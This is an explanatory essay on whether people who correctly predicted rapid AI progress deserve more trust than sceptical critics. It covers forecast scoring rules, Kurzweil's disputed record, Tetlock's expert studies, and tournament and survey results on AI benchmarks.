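# Do people who predicted AI progress correctly deserve more trust than critics who called language models stochastic parrots?

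## The dispute and the argument at its centre

People have argued for decades about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve and what it would do to the world. Some expected rapid progress, while others held that the newest systems only imitate human text or that progress would soon stall. The systems improved quickly, and people now disagree about whether those who expected this deserve more trust on open questions, such as how soon AI will automate most work and whether humans can keep control of it. Dylan Matthews (2026) argues in *The AI people have been right a lot* that they do, using his own mistake as his main evidence.

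In 2015 Matthews was a journalist at the news site Vox who wrote about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. He knew the movement for its work on malaria nets and cage-free eggs. That summer he went to its conference on Google's campus in California and found that most people there wanted to talk about the danger from AI. In his article about the conference, which the website NextBillion reposted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he feared that speculation about a technology that did not yet exist would draw the movement away from helping poor people and animals.

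Matthews now says that he was obviously wrong. In 2015 he took the silence of mainstream institutions as evidence that AI was not a big deal, reasoning that if it were, computer scientists would be putting out joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He has since decided that those institutions predict badly or have little reason to try. The larger change is that he now trusts the community that was predicting transformative AI more than a decade ago "much, much more" than he did.

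Matthews supports this with some later predictions. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts from that community, made forecasts about AI in 2025. He calls the forecasts very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Also in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. The figure seemed wildly high at the time, but when Matthews wrote, investment for 2026 was on course to reach $650–700 billion.

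Matthews does not claim that the people he met in 2015 assessed AI's dangers correctly; they disagreed with one another then and still do. He now responds with "extreme skepticism" to predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, which he would once have dismissed. He doubts that AI will be directing robot factories in the desert soon. He calls his new trust a blunt heuristic, and he discloses that he now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

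### Five steps

Many people reason as Matthews does, usually in fewer words. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. One group of people predicted in advance that AI would progress fast, and it did.
2. Their critics denied that this would happen.
3. The first group did better because its judgement was better. Luck does not explain the difference, and neither does choosing whom to credit once the results were known.
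4. That judgement carries over to the questions now in dispute.
5. The first group therefore deserves more trust than the critics on those questions.

The argument can fail at any step, and strength in one step does not make up for weakness in another. If each of the first four steps had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be only about 41%.

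The best-supported part of the argument is that AI progressed quickly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists some of the year's results, including thousands of previously unknown security flaws that AI systems found in widely used software, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic found with its model Claude. It is much less clear whether a definable group predicted this progress and whether its critics denied it.

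People who replied to Matthews mostly did not dispute the first step of the argument but questioned the fourth. One reader granted that the AI safety community had foreseen the course of the technology, then asked what its work had changed, since companies that want reliable products would have done much of that work anyway. Others pointed to the government safety institutes and outside evaluators that the community had helped to staff. Another reader went further than Matthews and proposed extending the same trust to people who think that AI systems might be conscious. This stretches step 4 a long way. A good record of predicting the pace of engineering is weak evidence about which systems have experiences, because nobody has yet been able to check a prediction of that kind.

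In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj suggests that some of the people who correctly foresaw the danger of AI then helped to create it. People who worried early about AI helped to invent the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, which turned crude text generators into usable assistants. They also worked out how predictably performance rises with scale, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened without them. Even so, the objection separates judgement about what will happen from judgement about what to do, and several of the open questions about AI concern what to do.

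### What counts as a forecast

Readers need some terms to check steps 1 and 2. A *language model* is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to estimate how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the words before it. It writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. Companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, which lets people compare systems with each other or with last year's. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers the examiners already know.

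A *forecast* here is a claim that others can check because it states an outcome, a date and preferably a probability or a number. No later event clearly counts for or against an opinion. Benjamin Todd (2026) gives examples of both in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, where he grades his own past statements. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so his estimate was far too low. Earlier in 2025 he had written that the leap after 2026 "might" bring problem-solving beyond the human level. Progress in mathematics has arguably borne him out, but because he wrote "might", slower progress would hardly have proved him wrong.

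Much of what people now treat as either side's record is opinion in this sense. The 2015 article is an example, because its central argument was not about the pace of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that the future could hold 10^52 human lives of 100 years each. If even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction is multiplied by that number, the expected benefit far exceeds that of any ordinary charity. Matthews objected that nobody could know how minute the reduction was. A $1,000 donation would save an expected 10^52 × 10^-17 = 10^35 lives if it lowered the risk by 10^-17, but only a tiny expected fraction of one life if it lowered the risk by 10^-66.

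Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that no one can seriously hold a probability as low as Matthews's 10^-66. He multiplied the chances of a tornado lifting an AI researcher into the air, a meteorite hitting him and terrorists blowing him up, all in a given second, by the chances of two lottery wins and a tied presidential election between two named candidates. The product was about 10^-65, ten times Matthews's figure. Alexander also pointed out that people worried about AI seldom rest their case on such calculations.

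I think most readers would agree that Alexander argued better in that exchange, but neither writer was forecasting AI progress, and eleven years of progress have not settled what a $1,000 donation achieves. Events did refute the article's underlying assumption that the technology was too remote to take seriously.

The other side of the comparison has the same problem. By Matthews's account, the people he met in 2015 were all open to the idea that AI might prove hugely important and improve quickly. They staked their careers on it, which shows that they were sincere, but not when they expected it to happen or how likely they thought it was. A person could sensibly devote a career to a danger with a 10% chance of occurring. The dated forecasts Matthews cites were made in 2024 by other people, whom he links to the 2015 conference through their shared community. Step 1 therefore needs either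 a record for each person or a reason to pool the community's predictions, including the bad ones.

### Neither side is one group

Four kinds of people get credit for being right about AI. Trend extrapolators, such as Todd, take a measured rate of improvement and extend it. They often use the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Williams reports that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Extrapolators don't need a theory of intelligence, only a reason to think the trend will continue.

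Leaders of AI companies also predicted fast progress, with inside knowledge and money at stake. Critics often suspect that their predictions are advertising. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that the leaders who now warn of catastrophe gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't show whether they predicted the technology or set out to build it. Ben Recht (2026), in *The Reverent in the Right*, reads many such forecasts as design documents. People worried about catastrophe, such as Bostrom, overlap with the company leaders but reason mainly about what very capable systems would do, and less about when they will arrive.

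Tournament forecasters include superforecasters, whom organisers select for high accuracy in earlier contests, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. They have the best general records of anyone in the dispute, but Todd finds that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

These groups disagree about the future, so trusting "the forecasters" gives no single answer. The estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) range from 2% to 25%. Experts gave the 2% figure for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The institute attributes the 25% figure, for the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two questions differ in wording and date, but hardly enough to explain a more than tenfold gap.

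The critics are just as mixed. One group, in which linguists are prominent, denies that large language models (LLMs) grasp meaning. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper, expresses this view. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, defends the phrase as a description of how the systems work and adds that "it doesn't matter what LLMs can do". If he is right about that, benchmark scores can neither refute nor support the critique.

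Researchers who expected limits to capability made a different sort of claim, which can be tested against events. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes academic colleagues who were confident that language models would soon plateau. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Someone can hold this view while acknowledging every advance so far.

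Other commentators expected the business to fail. The software engineer Dan Luu examines one of the best known in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. DeBoer also describes a bust, with failed share offerings, layoffs and customers who tire of unreliable chatbots, but he presents it as a plausible future and attaches no probabilities. He also holds the view about meaning and expects limits to capability, so one writer can make all three kinds of claim. The claims still need to be judged separately, because booming revenue would be evidence against a bust but would not help settle the question of meaning.

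Williams describes a further position, which he calls responsible scepticism and largely shares. Responsible sceptics accept that AI has advanced rapidly and doubt only that it will transform the world as fast or as completely as enthusiasts expect. Step 2 is not true of them. It would be guilt by association to count their doubts as refuted because other sceptics said that AI progress would stall.

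### Three meanings of credibility

The word "trust" in step 5 can mean three different attitudes. To *believe someone outright* is to adopt their view. To *give someone more weight* is to move some distance towards their view while still counting other evidence. To *give someone a hearing* is to examine their case before rejecting it. Suppose a reader puts the chance of some event at 2% and a forecaster with a good record puts it at 60%. A reader who believes the forecaster outright now says 60%. One who gives the forecaster more weight might say 10%. One who gives the forecaster a hearing may still say 2%, but reads the argument and might change the number afterwards.

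Matthews moves between the last two. His phrase "much, much more" trust is about weight, but the example he dwells on is about getting a hearing. The historian Edward Keenan held that the collectivisation of farming, not the 1917 revolution, was the real rupture in twentieth-century Russia. Colleagues could call the thesis crazy, but they had to take it seriously because nobody could call Keenan a fool. Matthews says he tries to take the same attitude to predictions of rapid job losses or self-improving AI. He never recommends believing the forecasters outright.

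The three attitudes need different amounts of evidence. Hearing the forecasters out takes little effort, and a few striking successes may be enough to justify it. Giving their views extra weight requires step 4 to hold at least in part, since their accuracy about benchmarks has to be some evidence of accuracy on the disputed question. Believing them outright requires far more evidence, because they would have to be so reliable on that question that a reader could set aside every other source, including the forecasters who disagree with them.

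A group's reputation can lower trust in its claims as well as raise it. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, which published *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, finds many of the ideas popular in the community around AI risk absurd. That community's prominence among the people warning about AI makes him more doubtful of the warnings, though he does not conclude that AI is therefore safe.

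Critics whose forecasts failed can deserve less trust and still deserve a hearing. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares a sceptic's visit to a conference on advanced AI to attending a service of someone else's faith, and argues that the debate needs such visitors. A critic with a poor forecasting record may still notice a weak inference that believers in advanced AI have stopped checking, and other people can test that objection without relying on the critic's record.

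## How to score a record of predictions

To judge a forecaster's record, we have to score each forecast, which requires a probability, a date, a clear threshold and an agreed way to decide whether the forecast came true. For example, "There is a 60% chance that an AI system will score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 31 December 2026, according to the benchmark's published results."

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has scored experts for four decades, checks the wording of questions with a "clairvoyance test". *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) explains that a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will this country be a formally declared nuclear power?" can fail, because people disagree about what counts as a declaration. Words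 such as Todd's "might" make a prediction just as hard to score. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context.

### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The *Brier score* is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability of the event and the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The *logarithmic score* is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under both rules, a lower score is better and 0 is perfect.

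Suppose that one person gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 30%.

| | Brier score, 5% | Brier score, 30% | Log score, 5% | Log score, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.90 | 0.49 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| It does not happen | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

If the event happens, both people count as wrong in a simple tally of hits and misses, since both thought it unlikely, but the first person scores much worse. If it does not happen, the first person scores better, but by a smaller margin. The gap of about 1.79 between the two log scores in the top row is the natural logarithm of 6, the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts (30% divided by 5%).

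The Brier and log rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score of just under 1.00, slightly worse than the 0.90 for someone who gave it 5%. Their log score is 6.91, more than twice as bad as the 5% forecaster's 3.00. Someone who called the event impossible gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal when comparing people who said "never" with people who said "probably not".

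Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Take a forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first term is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 30%, 0.27 if they state 5% and 0.30 if they state 0%. The same argument works for the log score.

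Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating their true belief and 0.30 for stating 0%, so they would do better by exaggerating.

### Calibration, difficulty and baselines

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, because no single outcome can show that "70%" was wrong. Calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

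A score also depends on how hard the questions are. A calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event as uncertain as a coin flip and 0.05 for one with a 95% chance. Critics described the AI forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions, as close to chance. The users' combined forecast had scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and stating random probabilities about 0.33. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability lay between about 30% and 70%. The reply is fair, but 64 questions is a small sample and Metaculus was defending its own product.

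I also think that 50% is too easy a baseline. If only one in ten of the events on a list usually happens, someone who knows only that can answer 10% every time and expect a score of 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.15 on the same list easily beats the 50% baseline but does worse than someone who uses only the base rate.

Comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions are weaker still. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes ForecastBench, a running comparison in which the best specialised AI systems score 68.8 out of 100 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The organisers adjust for difficulty, though they say the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

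A perfect record can be a sign of easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 bets. Luu attributes this to Caplan's habit of waiting for someone to make an extreme claim and then betting against it. That takes good judgement, and Caplan's willingness to bet is evidence that a claim is foolish. But someone who bets this way will never predict a large change until it is already very likely, so the method is of little use for identifying people who can foresee one.

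There is also no standard hit rate that counts as good, as Karnofsky (2022) notes in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He calls the long-range predictions of three science fiction writers "fine" based on hit rates between about 35% and 50%.

For AI, the two obvious baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues", and the same person can beat one and lose to the other. Almost anyone who expected rapid progress easily beats "no change". Far fewer people beat "the trend continues", and someone who only matched it has shown little more than trust that the trend would continue.

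### How grading goes wrong

The best-known disputed record belongs to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has argued since the 1980s that information technology improves exponentially. In the 1990s he wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which includes predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, and he was still giving that figure to Fortune (2017).

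Other assessments produced very different numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil himself had earlier assessed 108 predictions from the same book, instead of 147. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 predictions and asked two groups of volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. In 2022, Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 of 59 correct.

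| Grader | What was graded | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 predictions for 2009 | 30% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 predictions with dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

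The 86% and the 7% are scores for mostly different predictions, though people usually quote them as two verdicts on the same ones. Luu makes this mistake in his review of Ed Zitron's predictions, where he describes the 7% as the result for the exact predictions that supposedly came out 86% right. The mistake is understandable, because a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited the Wikipedia list in support of the 86%. But only about fifteen entries on the list are for 2009, and most are for 2019, which Kurzweil could not have graded in 2010. The later predictions seem to have been worse. In Armstrong's second survey, which covered 105 predictions for 2019, only 3 had an average rating that rounds to "true", by Luu's reading of the data.

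The rest of the gap comes from how the graders read the wording. Kurzweil predicted that computers with high-resolution displays would range from the size of rings, pins and credit cards up to that of a thin book. He marked this as essentially correct, citing the iPod nano and a computer worn on the wrist. Luu marked Wikipedia's version wrong because only the book-sized computers existed and the prediction uses "and", not "or". Kurzweil also defends a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye, saying that some soldiers had them and he never said they would be common. Luu points out, about a similar entry, that pilots already wore such displays in 1999, when the book came out. On Kurzweil's reading, then, the prediction was already true when he published it and could hardly have failed.

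A score also depends on how predictions are divided. The book says that intelligent roads will be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads will still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves as two predictions gives a 50% success rate, though the one that came true forecast no change. A commenter on Armstrong's results added that a forecaster can turn one belief, such as the belief that chips will keep improving, into a dozen predictions that all succeed or fail together.

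Armstrong's results are the fairest check on the 86%, because they cover the same book and the same year. Few volunteers rated more than a fraction of the list, and Luu distrusts ratings from an online community of enthusiasts, but both groups put Kurzweil at less than half of the 86% he gave himself. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". I would accept that for his predictions about 2009, and would not use either the 86% or the 7% to judge how far to believe him.

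It is harder to agree on how to score predictions that come true late. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM was due to switch one on in 2012, and he says he was only a few years off. He defends this way of scoring with the example of a bet. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test (roughly, convince judges in conversation that it is human) by 2029. Kurzweil says that if a computer first passes in 2033, he will lose the bet, but his picture of the future will still have been right, because his critics thought he was off by centuries.

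Tetlock and colleagues list "it will happen eventually" among the standard excuses of forecasters in trouble. I still think Kurzweil has a point when the disagreement is between "within decades" and "never". Luu graded his predictions of translating phones and music-composing software as misses, but both are now everyday products. Even so, anyone who had planned around Kurzweil's dates would have lost money. Forecasters can avoid arguments about how much credit a late success deserves by stating probabilities for several dates in advance. If Kurzweil had said 50% by 2029 and 80% by 2040, and the prediction came true in 2033, his Brier scores would be 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.04 for the second.

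Scenarios cause a similar confusion. A scenario describes one possible future year by year, and its writer often chooses the single most likely path. Readers then mistake the date in the story for the writer's median, the date by which the writer thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two can be years apart. Suppose a writer gives an event a 15% chance of happening in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, with the remaining probability split between later years and its never happening. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the total first passes 50%. If 2027 passes without the event, critics will say the writer was wrong, although the writer gave that outcome an 85% chance. Admirers will make the same mistake if the event happens in 2027, praising the writer for a confident prediction when the writer gave that year only a 15% chance.

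The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, shows that people can grade themselves with more discipline than Kurzweil did. Each edition since 2018 has ended with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The next edition publicly marks each prediction and gives a reason, and the team does not edit the original wording. Of the 69 predictions marked so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial successes and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial successes.

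The team counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true after its deadline. In 2023, the team predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody was known to have done so by the deadline, so the team marked the prediction wrong, even though spending reached that level soon afterward.

The team can still be generous when it grades its own predictions. Its predictions from 2025 produced 2 hits, 5 partial successes and 3 misses, so its success rate for that year is 20% if partial successes count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The team warns readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts. It also notes that its results shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of its predictions are of specific and fairly unusual events. I think the lack of probabilities in the published record is a bigger problem, because without them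 nobody can compute a Brier score or check whether the team is calibrated.

### Where the demand for scores came from

The idea that public experts should be scored this way owes most to a study that Tetlock began in the 1980s. According to Harford, he had noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about the most basic facts of the cold war, and wondered what their expertise amounted to. He collected predictions for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

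Tetlock's study covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives 82,361 forecasts, perhaps because it counts each question's three possible answers separately. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts rated each answer from 0 to 10 by how likely they thought it was. One question was whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. This format let Tetlock check the experts' calibration and compare them with crude rules such as always predicting the most common outcome.

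Tetlock's study found that experts were overconfident, had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates, and struggled to do better in their own field than experts from other fields. People who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than hedgehogs, who explained most things by one big idea. Tetlock and colleagues say the study did not show the popular version of the result, in which the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

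Caplan has objected that the study's design made random guessing look too good. As Collins recounts the objection in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the questions were hard and the experts could choose only among sensible answers, so random guessing never produced anything absurd, such as growth of a million per cent. If some questions had been easy, the experts would have beaten random guessing by a wide margin. Collins accepts this but replies that extrapolation is the right baseline anyway, and the experts did poorly against it.

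Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so nobody could use the results to decide which pundit to believe. By contrast, the forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 had public winners. It used Brier scores on more than 200 questions. Tetlock's team won, and the top 2% of its forecasters each year became the first superforecasters.

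## How forecasters, researchers and company leaders did

In June 2022 Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament that compared superforecasters' and domain experts' forecasts about the biggest threats to humanity, including AI. Results for whole groups are the best place to start testing step 1, because they include the people who guessed badly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants discussed their forecasts for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's forecasts much. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

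By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Among these, MATH tests models on competition problems for school students, MMLU on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY on questions about long passages of text.

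| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the outcomes as independent. The same improvement in language models led to all four, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence with a ratio between 2 and 4. Neither group expected what happened. On the olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95 (lower is better), while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

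Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters did worse on AI, so they must have done better on other questions, and they were closer on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

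The experts expected faster technical progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may expect their own field to move fast, as AI did, which would explain both results. If so, the experts' lead on AI is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears from the table.

Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to narrowly beat "no change" but not "the trend continues".

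Smaller contests had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin, and still did in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the combined forecast of Metaculus users were the best calibrated. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in another Metaculus tournament, which offered prize money, underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated the growth of computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

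### People who already expected fast progress

The tournament brought together people with very different views of AI. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people whose views were much more alike. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and few had more than five years' experience in AI. These respondents closely resemble the group described in step 1.

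The respondents forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of sales, scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
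| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the five benchmarks were good, missing by a wide margin only on Cybench. A forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong on all five. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of those ranges did contain it, so respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well.

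The near-perfect figure for FrontierMath is partly due to luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

The respondents predicted revenue and public concern less accurately than benchmark results. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, and only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the true figure. Many had started from a revenue figure that was already some months old and assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They overestimated public concern, expecting it to rise to 2% when it barely changed, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

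They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models are. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the rating for models acting on their own would rise, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance of a rise for biological, chemical and similar weapons, but that rating rose too. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help a person with only basic training.

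Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, the two forecasters whom Matthews praises, came third and fourteenth in the survey, ahead of nearly everyone else who took part. The survey median is better evidence for step 1, because nobody chose it after seeing the results. It supports the narrow claim that a definable group of people who expected rapid progress forecast one year of benchmark scores well. It can't show that their outlook made them accurate, because few sceptics took part and respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner.

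### The expert panel

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters. So far the panel has mostly expected slower progress than has occurred. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

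The test had only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but the test is too small to show that five years of progress happened in a few weeks.

Reviewing several of the panel's other forecasts, Todd finds that most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and systems reached that level in April. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The panel and Todd both correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

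Superforecasters seem to have underestimated how soon AI would match them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses the panel's predictions of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2033. By mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters.

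Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial reason to do so, but it also has evidence. Metaculus reports that its professional forecasters still beat AI systems "by a large margin" in quarterly contests where both answer the same fresh questions. These contests are a fairer test than ForecastBench, whose human forecasts date from 2024, though they cover only short-term questions. The panel's dates may still turn out to be reasonable.

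The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 stands for "the technology of the century", such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, so readers who trust them less because of their old forecasts should also consider that they now largely agree with the experts.

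Neither group's longer forecasts are easy to check. The panel's median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a forecast of when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. Similarly, the panel's "23% chance" of very rapid progress by 2030 is an estimate of the share of panellists who will say that events most resemble the rapid scenario. The institute had misreported this as a plain probability, and corrected the wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake.

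### Famous mathematics problems

The largest known miss is in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that came out in 2026. By Todd's account, their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, thirty years away. Any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, would have counted. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, about the equations that govern fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the researchers answered. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's mathematician found with Claude, followed in November in a form that computers could check step by step.

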